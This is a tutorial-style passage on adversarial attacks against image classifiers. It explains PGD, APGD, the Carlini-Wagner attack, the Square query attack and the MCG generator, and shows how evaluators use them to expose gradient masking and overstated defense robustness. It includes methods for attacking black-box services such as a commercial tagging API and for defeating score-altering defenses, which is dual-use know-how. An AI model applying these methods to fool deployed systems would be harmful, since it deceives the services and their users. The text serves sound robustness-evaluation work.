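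The update uses only the sign of each gradient entry because an ℓ∞ budget lets every value move by the full amount, however little it contributes. For other norms, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule of stepping in the direction that raises the loss fastest for a given length under that norm. For ℓ2, this direction is the gradient divided by its length, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

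### Iterations, restarts and step size

A claim of robustness to PGD means little without the attack's settings. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on 7-step PGD with the ε and α of the example above. It classified 50.0% of images correctly under that attack, but only 45.8% with 20 steps. Seven steps can change a pixel value by at most 14 levels, and the permitted range is 16 levels wide, so a value that starts at one edge can't reach the other.

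Restarts repeat the attack from new random starting points, and an image counts as robust only if every run fails. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, another of their networks scored 93.2% against a 40-step attack from one start. The score fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 starts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

Restarts sometimes find errors that extra steps don't. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack was extended to 100 steps. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. He used a subset of 1,000 images, so sampling error could explain a point or two of that drop, but probably not all of it.

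Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that an attack has run for enough iterations by doubling the number and confirming that the success rate doesn't rise. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks to level off within 100 to 1,000 iterations with a step size of 1/255. However, an attack can also level off because it is stuck. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven fixed step sizes between 2ε and ε/100. The loss stopped rising after a few iterations for all but the smallest steps, and the smallest steps gave no better final results. A step of 2ε moves every value with a nonzero gradient entry to an edge of its range, so the attack never tests the interior, while very small steps keep the attack near its starting point.

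Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. However, their evidence concerns the cross-entropy loss, and an attacker can maximize a different loss.

### Why cross-entropy gradients can vanish

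Let zᵢ be the logit of class i, pᵢ its probability and y the true class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ.

If the network is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term is nearly zero. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 0 and the first class is correct. Its probability is 0.88, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all logits by 100 leaves the predicted label of every image unchanged but reduces the second class's probability to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

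Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defense. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness without changing the classifier's decisions.

Other losses avoid the problem. The margin loss, which comes from the CW attack, is the highest wrong logit minus the true one:

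max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y.

It is positive exactly when the network errs, and it doesn't flatten out as confidence grows. It still depends on the scale of the logits: in the example it is −2 before the multiplication and −200 after. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

DLR = (max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

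This equals −2/5 = −0.4 in the example, both before and after. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes another remedy, a loss called MIFPE, which keeps cross-entropy but first divides the logits by the gap between the two largest. The gap then always equals 1, so the second most likely class always has e⁻¹, or about 37%, of the most likely class's probability.

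### APGD: automatic step size

Croce and Hein also replaced the fixed step size. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) leaves the user to choose only the number of iterations. It starts with a step of 2ε, which is 16 levels at the usual budget, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 iterations these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

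- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since.

Each time the step size is halved, the search resumes from the best image found so far. Large early steps explore the permitted set, and small later ones refine the best image. Each update keeps part of the previous movement (momentum), which steadies the search while the steps are large.

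Croce and Hein compared the methods on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The table gives average robust accuracy in percent. Its results for fixed-step PGD use momentum and a step size of ε/4, the version that was most often the strongest.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed step | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |
| APGD | 54.00 | 49.46 | 48.53 |

Changing the loss removes more than 4 points of false robustness, and the automatic step size removes another 1 or 2. The tight clustering of cross-entropy maxima that Mądry and colleagues observed therefore doesn't show that an image has no adversarial example. The margin loss and DLR perform similarly on average, but the margin loss was up to 21% worse on individual models and never more than 5% better. Some fixed step size worked better than APGD on several models, mainly ones with masked gradients, where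 the extreme step of 2ε worked best.

APGD with these losses is now part of the AutoAttack package. Its most effective variant is targeted, and it is slow because it repeats the attack for several wrong classes. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) describes an untargeted attack that gets almost the same result with less computation. It uses cross-entropy to initialize the attack and DLR for the main search. The best version adds a few early steps that push the image away from the tenth-ranked class until the class rankings settle.

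On a CIFAR-10 network with 92.44% clean accuracy and a perturbation budget of 8/255, APGD reduced accuracy to 70.28% with cross-entropy loss and 68.23% with DLR loss. The new version, which uses cross-entropy first and then DLR, reduced it to 67.44% in 275 seconds, while targeted APGD reduced it to 67.29% in 1,938 seconds. The choice of loss mattered more on a CIFAR-100 network, where accuracy fell to 44.06% with cross-entropy, 38.94% with the new version and 38.81% with the targeted attack. Using DLR before cross-entropy was consistently weaker than the reverse order.

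### How CW works

CW starts from a different problem: find the smallest perturbation δ that makes the classifier output a chosen target class t. Gradient methods can't handle the condition "the label is t" directly, because a label jumps from one value to another. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a smoother term and minimized

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

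The first part is the squared size of the change. The second, f, measures how far the target's logit trails the highest other logit. With κ = 0, f is positive while the target trails, and minimizing it pushes the image toward the target class. Once the target's logit matches the highest other logit, f stays at zero and only the distance term acts, pulling the image back toward the original. The search therefore settles at the decision boundary, the set of images where two classes tie. For an untargeted attack, f instead measures how far the true class's logit exceeds the highest wrong-class logit.

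The constant c balances the two parts. If c is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its label. If it is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with larger changes. Carlini and Wagner find a good value for each image by binary search. When they compared loss functions, they used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image, compared with 20 steps in a common PGD test.

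Carlini and Wagner also tried cross-entropy in place of the logit margin. Its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, which is roughly 500,000 times larger. If the weight c is large enough to start the search, the cross-entropy term then overwhelms the distance term near the boundary. For random targets on MNIST, cross-entropy gave an average ℓ2 distance of 4.35, against 3.47 for the margin.

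A valid image also needs every value to lie between 0 and 1. Clipping values after each step can confuse optimizers that use momentum, so Carlini and Wagner changed variables. They let the optimizer adjust an unrestricted number w for each color value and set

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1).

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the result is always valid: w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 1 gives 0.88.

The confidence parameter κ sets how far past the decision boundary the search must go. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by 20. A larger κ requires a larger change to the image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* calls adversarial examples found with κ = 0 low-confidence and those found with larger κ high-confidence.

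### The defeat of defensive distillation

CW ended confidence in defensive distillation, which had seemed to cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a "temperature" T, often 100, so the network learns to produce much larger logits. The division is removed at test time, but the logits stay large. In one measurement by Carlini and Wagner, the logits' absolute values summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. The cross-entropy gradient then rounded to zero, as in the example above, and the existing attacks stalled.

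In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled the logits back down and made two other small changes to an existing attack, which then succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images. A month later they published CW, which succeeded on every image they tried. Distillation increased the average ℓ2 size of CW's changes for random targets from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 changes were still too small to see. Raising the distillation temperature on MNIST from 1 to 100 had no effect on the distance CW needed, though it had reduced an older attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%.

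### A fixed budget or the smallest change

A PGD run tests whether the classifier makes an error within a chosen budget, while a CW run estimates the smallest change that causes one. Suppose CW finds errors on all four test images, at ℓ2 distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3. Robust accuracy is then at most 50% at a budget of 0.5 and at most 25% at a budget of 1. A tester can get bounds for other budgets from the same CW run, whereas PGD needs a new run for each. Each CW distance is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because a better search might find a smaller change.

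CW searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so accuracy under CW is meaningful only with a distance limit. With no limit, an attacker can replace the image entirely, so Athalye and colleagues treat anything short of 100% success by unbounded CW as a sign that the search got stuck. "CW" can also refer to an attack with a fixed budget. Mądry and colleagues use the name for a result they got by maximizing the margin loss with PGD inside the usual ℓ∞ budget. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 46.8% under 30 steps of that attack, close to the 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Such a figure measures robustness at that budget and doesn't show how small a change could fool the network.

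### Why CW often looks weak against an unknown preprocessor

In gray-box tests, CW is often much less effective than PGD. For example, the MART variant of Tang and Zhang's purifier kept far more accuracy against two attacks that minimize ℓ2 distance than against PGD. This is probably because a minimal change moves the image only just past the decision boundary of the classifier the attacker used, so almost any further processing can move it back.

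Suppose the true class leads by 4 logits, and that lead shrinks in proportion to the perturbation. CW with κ = 0 might stop when the true class trails by 0.04, a shift of 4.04 in the margin. A blur that removes 5% of the perturbation reverses about 0.2 of that shift, which is enough to restore the correct label. With κ = 2, the attack continues until the true class trails by 2, a shift of 6, so the blur would have to remove a third of the perturbation to restore the label. PGD examples also tend to be harder to undo, because PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed and can use the whole perturbation budget.

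Experiments with JPEG compression fit this account. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often reversed small FGSM perturbations but failed as the perturbations grew. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) found that JPEG easily removed perturbations made by DeepFool, another minimal-change attack. The largest improvement came from compression at quality 100, which hardly alters an image.

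Evaluators often leave κ at zero. *An Efficient Pre-processing Method to Eliminate Adversarial Effects* (2019) uses that setting to test a preprocessor, the kind of defense for which it is least informative. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the CW component of a combined attack tested against JPEG and other preprocessing defenses. A more informative gray-box test raises κ in stages and reports which of the resulting examples stay within the claimed budget. No single value of κ suits every network, because a logit margin of 20 is large for an ordinary network and tiny for a distilled one.

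A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) shows how much κ can matter. LID describes how the data fills the space around an input. The estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k from the input to its k nearest neighbors, measured inside the network's layers:

LID = −1 / [ average of log(rᵢ / r_k) ].

A point's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is high when its neighbors lie at nearly equal distances from it. Xingjun Ma and colleagues found higher LID values for adversarial examples than for normal images and trained a detector on the difference, using CW examples with κ = 0. They didn't propose the detector as a defense, but they tried to evade it with an adaptive attack, which never succeeded.

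Athalye and colleagues found that an attacker could ignore the detector. They made high-confidence adversarial examples on the plain classifier, using no information about LID and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, half the usual one. Accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of these images as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

Retraining didn't solve the problem. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, trained a separate CIFAR-10 detector for each value of κ and tested it on CW examples made with the same value. The detectors caught 89% of the examples at κ = 0, 65% at κ = 10, 43% at κ = 20 and 40% at κ = 40. A detector trained on a mixture of all the values caught fewer than 45% at every setting, including κ = 0. A related attack that also penalizes the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) evaded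 detection most of the time even at κ = 0, so closeness to the boundary isn't the whole explanation. The original detector had apparently learned to recognize one attack at one setting.

### What survival shows in each setting

| Attack survived | Gray-box: computed on the classifier alone | White-box: computed through the whole defense |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at budget ε | The defense handles full-sized perturbations made for the bare classifier | The search found no error within ε, which is good evidence if the gradients are usable, the loss fits the defense and the attack has converged |
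| CW, κ = 0 | The defense handles changes that barely cross the boundary, as mild smoothing often does | The smallest change found is larger than the stated distance |
| CW, large κ | The defense also handles changes that go well past the boundary | Little more than κ = 0 if the defense is deterministic; if it is random, the error is less likely to depend on a lucky draw |

Failing a gray-box test within the claimed budget refutes a defense's claim, but passing one is only weak evidence for it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* tested two detectors trained to recognize CW examples of MNIST digits. In the gray-box test, they caught 98.5% and 98% of new CW examples. In the white-box test, CW treated the classifier and detector as a single classifier with an extra "adversarial" class and aimed for one of the ordinary classes. It succeeded on every image, and the average distance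 from the original image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26 for one detector and 2.31 for the other.

A white-box score can hold up much better. Athalye and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, using up to 10,000 iterations where needed, and it kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, in line with the original claim. That network has usable gradients, but when a defense blocks or randomizes them, the attacker first needs a way to compute gradients through it, as the section on BPDA and EOT explains.

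A white-box attack with usable gradients can still optimize the wrong loss. Yu and colleagues studied a defense that gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a "dummy" twin. The model learns to classify adversarial examples as the twin of their true class, and the system then converts the twin's label back to the correct one. Ordinary attacks lower the true class's logit, which tends to raise the twin's and so keep the final answer correct. At 8/255, the defense's accuracy was 60.64% under PGD, 71.72% under CW and 56.80% under AutoAttack. When Yu and colleagues changed the loss to lower both logits together, accuracy fell to 35.60% with 100 iterations and to 26.42% with 1,000 iterations that included targeted attacks.

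## Query attacks: Square and the MCG generator

A query attack needs only the system's answers, unlike PGD and CW, which need the gradient of the loss. The attacker submits an altered image and uses the answer to choose the next one. This makes it possible to attack an online service without seeing inside it. Evaluators also use query attacks on their own models to check a PGD result when they suspect that the gradients are unreliable.

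### Score feedback, label feedback and the query budget

A score-based attack receives the logits or probabilities for each class, while a decision-based attack receives only the winning label. Scores also show the effect of changes too small to alter the label, so score-based attacks need far fewer queries. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), strong score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, while decision-based attacks need thousands.

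The gap also appears against defended models. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. The score-based Square attack fooled it on 16.05% of images, and the decision-based SignFlip attack fooled it on 4.29%.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe two ways to use scores. One is to estimate the gradient. The attacker moves the image a small distance μ in each of m random directions uᵢ, measures how the loss f changes, and averages the directions in proportion to the changes:

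estimated gradient = (1/m) Σ [ (f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ ] · uᵢ.

The attacker then takes a PGD step using the estimate. Each estimate takes about m queries, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a practical m gives only a rough direction. Square uses the other method, random search, which tries a random change and keeps it if the loss improves.

The query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker may make for one image. It is separate from the perturbation budget ε. Published values vary widely. Square's designers allowed 10,000 queries, while the Torchattacks library allows 5,000 per restart by default. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) used 2,500. An image counts as robust if the attack runs out of queries before it succeeds, so a low limit makes a defense look better.

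A low query limit can be realistic for an attack on a real service. Fu and colleagues mention defenses that check past queries for signs of an attack, which limits how many an attacker can send. But an evaluator who owns the model doesn't face this constraint.

Papers usually average the number of queries over successful attacks only, which can make a weak attack look fast. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (Yin, Zhang et al., 2023) reports that the SimBA attack needed a median of 22 queries against an ImageNet model protected by random noise, but it succeeded on only 10.5% of the images, presumably the easiest ones.

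### How Square works

Square comes from *Square Attack* (2019), by Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and colleagues. Under an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Starting point: divide the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each color channel by either +ε or −ε, chosen at random.
2. Proposal: place a square at a random position. For each color channel, choose +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every pixel in the square.
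3. Projection: return the values to the permitted range, as in PGD.
4. Decision: query the system with the new image. Keep the change if the margin loss is lower than the best so far, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the system gives a wrong label or the queries run out.

The margin loss here is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. This is the CW margin from the previous section with its sign reversed, so the attacker tries to lower it and succeeds when it drops below zero.

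The step of 2ε puts every value in the square at an edge of its permitted range. The color value of 120 from the earlier example may range from 112 to 128, and after the stripes it is at either 112 or 128. Adding 16 levels moves 112 to 128. It also moves 128 to 144, which the projection returns to 128. The whole square is then shifted by +ε from the original image in that channel, whatever its previous perturbation. Square therefore uses no queries on the interior of the permitted set, where a change would use only part of the budget.

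The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On ImageNet, the first ones cover about 5% of a 224 × 224 image, or 50 × 50 pixels. In a run of 10,000 queries, the area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, so the last squares are about 3 pixels wide. Large squares make fast progress at first, but later they would overwrite too much of what the search has already found. The schedule scales with the query limit, so a run limited to 1,000 queries differs from the first 1,000 queries of a longer run.

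The square shape suits attacks on convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image and respond to patterns in neighboring pixels. A square completely fills more of these filter windows than a long strip or scattered pixels of the same total area.

Square easily fools ordinary networks. When Yin and colleagues ran it on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-18 with ε = 0.05, it succeeded on every image and took 72.8 queries on average.

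### Why Square can reveal gradient masking

Square compares values of the loss and never uses its slope, so a defense can't stop it just by making gradients vanish or point the wrong way. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 defense called post-averaging, which averages the classifier's output over random points around the image. Its accuracy was 88.4% under PGD but 15.8% under Square. They also tested models trained to keep their logits small or similar across images. Earlier evaluators had broken these models by restarting PGD up to 10,000 times, and in most cases a single run of Square did about as well.

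If Square finds adversarial examples for many images where PGD found none at the same perturbation budget, the gradient attack is flawed, because it missed examples that existed within that budget.

Square's success can also depend on whether it receives logits or softmax probabilities. In the earlier example, multiplying a network's logits by 100 turned 5, 3 and 0 into 500, 300 and 0. If a proposed square changes them to 490, 310 and 0, the logit margin falls from 200 to 180, so Square keeps the change when it uses logits. But the softmax probability of the true class rounds to exactly 1 both before and after, so an attacker who sees only probabilities can't detect the improvement. An evaluator with access to the logits should run Square on them.

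When a model's gradients are usable, Square is much weaker than a good white-box attack. Djilani and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack, which includes Square, on adversarially trained ImageNet models at 4/255. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Model | AutoAttack | Square |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 20.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 16.05 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87 | 15.09 |
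| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01 | 8.9 |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 8.65 |

Square's success rate was about 32% to 41% of AutoAttack's on these models. Running Square alone on Swin-L would have missed about two thirds of the vulnerable images. So if Square does no better than PGD, that is only weak evidence that a defense is robust, though Square succeeding where PGD fails is still strong evidence of gradient masking.

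### Noisy and altered scores

Square compares two scores to decide whether to keep a change, so a defense can interfere by making the comparison unreliable. Suppose a proposed square lowers the true margin by 0.02, and the defense adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each margin it returns. The difference between two such readings has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so Square rejects this useful change 39% of the time and accepts a change that raises the margin by 0.02 equally often. If noise makes one reading very low, Square stores it as the best so far and may then reject real improvements for a long time.

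An attacker can average out the noise by querying each image repeatedly. Using 25 queries for each image instead of one cuts the error rate in this example from 39% to 8%. Javeri and colleagues make the general objection to random defenses that a determined attacker can average over the randomness or increase the query budget.

Other defenses alter the scores in a systematic way instead. One of them, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), keeps the predicted label but returns a different margin. In its linear version, a true margin L becomes

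2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and τ sets the length of the intervals. With τ = 6, a true margin of 5 becomes 1, and a true margin of 4 becomes 2. The attacker has made progress, but the reported margin has gone up, so Square discards the change.

An attacker can get around this by reversing the rule and keeping changes that raise the reported margin. After reviewers pointed out this weakness, AAA's designers proposed a second version, AAA-sine, meant to mislead attackers who follow either rule. Fu and colleagues weakened both versions with a modified Square that starts with the normal rule and switches to the other rule each time it gets stuck. They also tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change that looks bad, but less often as the attack goes on. The table gives the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images that the undefended network had classified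 correctly, with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries. DLD is Fu and colleagues' own defense.

| Defense | No attack | Standard Square | Reversing | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 58.1 |
| Random input noise (level 0.02) | 95.8 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 56.2 |
| AAA-linear | 100 | 73.4 | 22.2 | 61.9 |
| AAA-sine | 100 | 52.4 | 36.8 | 55.9 |
| DLD | 100 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 60.9 |

AAA-linear looked like the best of the four defenses under the standard attack but was the worst under the reversing attack. The attacker needed no extra access and only had to guess what the defense was doing. DLD mixes two mappings within each interval, so a better image may get either a lower or a higher reported margin. As a result, neither attack's rule reliably selects better images, and DLD's worst result in these tests was 60.9%.

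That figure overstates the network's robust accuracy at this budget, which is at most 1.6%. DLD changes the scores but never the label, so a protected network mislabels exactly the same images as the unprotected one. Standard Square found adversarial examples for all but 1.6% of the test images on the unprotected network, and those examples also fool the protected one. DLD makes them harder to find through score queries, which may be useful, but Fu and colleagues note that it neither helps nor harms against label-only attacks.

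The same applies to the defense that Javeri and colleagues propose, which also preserves the label. It chooses the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker would estimate points as far as possible from the true one, while keeping the total change to the probabilities within a set limit. Because the output isn't random, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query.

Javeri and colleagues describe the slowdown for gradient-estimation attacks as provable, but their theorem shows only that the defense loosens an upper bound on the gradient remaining after a certain number of steps. Fast progress is no longer guaranteed, but the attack could still be fast. Fu and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier noise defense, whose analysis gave only upper bounds where it needed lower ones.

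### What a small query limit hides

Yin and colleagues tested Square against another noise defense, also on a WideResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, but allowed 10,000 queries, and the attack succeeded on 88.9% of images. In Fu and colleagues' test, which allowed 2,500 queries, noise left about half of the images correctly classified. The query limit may explain only part of the gap, because the two tests used different images and possibly different amounts of noise.

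A limit of a few hundred queries would have made the noise defense look much more robust than it was. Successful Square attacks against it took a median of 154 queries but a mean of 1,487.8, so the slower half of them must have averaged more than 2,800. On the undefended network the mean was 136.1, so the noise made Square about eleven times slower on average.

Plotting accuracy against the number of queries shows whether accuracy is still falling at the query limit. With a randomized defense, the evaluator should also submit each final image several more times, because an attack that stops at the first wrong label may have succeeded only by chance.

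### How MCG learns to propose perturbations

Square starts its attack on each image with random stripes, using nothing learned from earlier images. Yin and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who has already fooled a model on many images should be able to start from a better guess. Their Meta Conditional Generator (MCG) is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a candidate perturbation.

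The generator is a conditional flow model called c-Glow. It turns a random vector z, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, into a perturbation δ through a chain of functions that also take the image x as input. Different draws of z give different perturbations for the same image. Every function in the chain is invertible, so it is possible to start from a given perturbation, work back to its z and calculate exactly how likely the model was to produce it:

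log p(δ | x) = log p(z) + Σⱼ log |det Jⱼ|.

Here Jⱼ is the matrix of derivatives of the j-th inverse function, and its determinant measures how much that function stretches or compresses space.

Both stages of training use a surrogate model that the attacker owns, not the target. In the pre-training stage, Yin and colleagues ran 50-step PGD (ε = 0.05, step size 0.01) on the surrogate to produce a large set of perturbations. They then trained c-Glow to give these perturbations a high likelihood.

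Pre-training teaches the generator to imitate PGD, but it doesn't test whether the generator's own perturbations fool anything. The meta-training stage does. Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one, and here each task is to fool the surrogate on one image. The loss for image i is

Lᵢ = max( 0, g_y(x + δ) − max_{j≠y} g_j(x + δ) ),

where g gives the surrogate's score for each class. It is Square's margin loss, except that it stops at zero once the surrogate makes an error.

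Let φ stand for the generator's weights. The inner update copies them and adapts the copy to one image:

φᵢ = Adam(Lᵢ, φ, k, α).

This means k steps of Adam, a common training algorithm, starting from φ with learning rate α. Yin and colleagues used k = 4 and α = 0.0003, and drew a fresh perturbation at each step. After doing this for a batch of n = 16 images, they moved the shared weights a small way toward the average of the adapted copies. This outer update follows a method called Reptile:

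φ ← φ + β · (1/n) Σ (φᵢ − φ), with β = 0.0006.

Suppose one shared weight is 1.00, and adapting it to each of the two images in a batch gives 1.10 and 1.04. The average shift is 0.07, so the shared weight moves by 0.0006 × 0.07, to 1.000042. Over many batches, the shared weights settle at values that a few steps can adapt to a new image.

### How MCG uses the target's answers

Once the attack begins, MCG can learn from the target. The target's weights are hidden, so the attacker can't train the generator on it directly, and goes through the surrogate instead:

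1. Tune the surrogate so that its outputs match the scores the target gave for earlier images, with and without their perturbations, and for the current image without one. Yin and colleagues adjusted only the last three layers.
2. Tune the generator for the current image on the updated surrogate, using the same inner update as in training.
3. Draw a perturbation and use it to start another query attack.
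4. Record the target's answers for step 1 of the next attack.

For earlier images, the loss in step 1 is

CE(g(x + δ), f(x + δ)) + CE(g(x), f(x)),

where f is the target, g is the surrogate and CE is the cross-entropy between their outputs. For the current image, only the second term applies.

MCG's output is a starting point for another attack. Square can start from MCG's perturbation instead of random stripes and search for squares from there. NES, which estimates gradients from random samples, can use the generator's whole distribution instead of a single perturbation. If the first perturbation fools the target, the attack ends after one query.

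### Results on undefended models

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images with ε = 0.031 and a limit of 10,000 queries, using a ResNet-18 as the surrogate. In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-PreAct-110, Square alone succeeded on every image. Starting it from MCG cut the mean number of queries from 227.3 to 39.7 and the median from 144.5 to 1, so MCG's first perturbation was enough for at least half of the images. For targeted attacks, the mean fell from 504.7 to 92.3 and the median from 369 to 20.

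The ImageNet tests used ε = 0.05 and a ResNet-50 surrogate. Against a ResNet-18, MCG lowered Square's mean query count from 72.8 to 31.7. Against Inception v3, whose architecture is less like the surrogate's, it lowered the count from 210.8 to 123.8.

These ImageNet figures cover only ten randomly chosen classes. Yin and colleagues trained the generator on training images from the same ten classes, so its training data included hundreds of pictures similar to those attacked. In a harder test, they split ten classes into two groups of five and trained the surrogate and the generator on one group and the target on the other. MCG then reduced Square's mean query count against a ResNet-18 from 288.1 to 220.1, a saving of 24%, compared with 56% in the earlier test. Another attack, SignHunter, needed slightly more queries with MCG (161.0, up from 142.2). An attacker who doesn't know what data the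 target was trained on should expect a smaller benefit.

MCG also improved attacks on Imagga, a commercial image-tagging service whose training data is unknown. The goal was to remove the top three tags from each of 100 ImageNet pictures with at most 500 queries. With MCG, Square's success rate rose from 49% to 69%, and SignHunter's from 51% to 82%.

### Results on defended models

Yin and colleagues also attacked four defended ImageNet models, with the same ε of 0.05 and limit of 10,000 queries. FastAdv and FreeAdv are two faster forms of adversarial training. The table gives success rates as percentages, with Square's mean number of queries in parentheses.

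| Target | NES | MCG + NES | Square | MCG + Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, WideResNet-50 | 13.2 | 98.9 | 100 (140.9) | 100 (57.5) |
| Random noise, WideResNet-50 | 76.6 | 81.7 | 88.9 (1,487.8) | 90.7 (307.4) |
| FastAdv, ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 92.4 (940.5) | 92.4 (864.9) |
| FreeAdv, ResNet-50 | 15.7 | 22.4 | 91.4 (871.3) | 91.4 (724.9) |

The most striking result is on the JPEG-defended model, where adding MCG raised the success rate of NES from 13.2% to 98.9%. The 13.2% would have made the defense look strong to an evaluator who tried only NES, but it mostly reflects a weakness of NES. NES estimates gradients from small changes to the image, and compression probably rounds many of them away. MCG supplies a full-sized perturbation that survives compression, and the median number of queries with MCG was 1. Square, which also makes full-sized changes, broke the same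 defense on every image even without MCG.

On the two adversarially trained models, MCG somewhat reduced the number of queries Square needed but didn't raise its success rate. Yin and colleagues explain that adversarial training moves the decision boundaries away from those of an ordinary model, and their surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50. Perturbations that work on the surrogate are therefore a poor guide to what will work on the target. Square doesn't depend on a surrogate, and without MCG it succeeded on 92.4% of images against FastAdv.

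Square's 92.4% success rate is far above the 16.05% that Djilani and colleagues measured on another adversarially trained ResNet-50, probably mainly because the perturbation budget was larger. An ε of 0.05 is 12.75 levels on the scale of 0 to 255, more than three times the 4 levels that Djilani and colleagues allowed. The training methods and test images also differed. Success rates for Square are hard to interpret without both the perturbation budget and the query budget.

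### MCG with and without queries

An attacker can also use MCG without first querying the target. The generator produces one perturbation, and the attacker submits it as the only attempt. This is a transfer attack, which relies on the fact that adversarial examples for one model often fool others. Yin and colleagues measured how often a single attempt succeeded on ImageNet, again with a ResNet-50 surrogate. In the table, "tuned on the surrogate" means that the generator adapted to each image using a surrogate trained without any information from the target.

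| Target | PGD on the surrogate | MCG, no tuning | MCG, tuned on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 35.5 | 56.8 | 57.9 |
| VGG-16 | 29.6 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| WideResNet-50 | 36.6 | 49.5 | 50.1 |
| Inception v3 | 15.7 | 26.4 | 26.4 |

MCG transfers better than PGD here. Yin and colleagues suggest that PGD overfits the surrogate because it follows that model's exact gradient for one image, whereas the generator has learned what works across many images. When the target was the surrogate itself, however, 100-step PGD succeeded on every image and MCG on only 74%, so MCG cannot replace a white-box attack.

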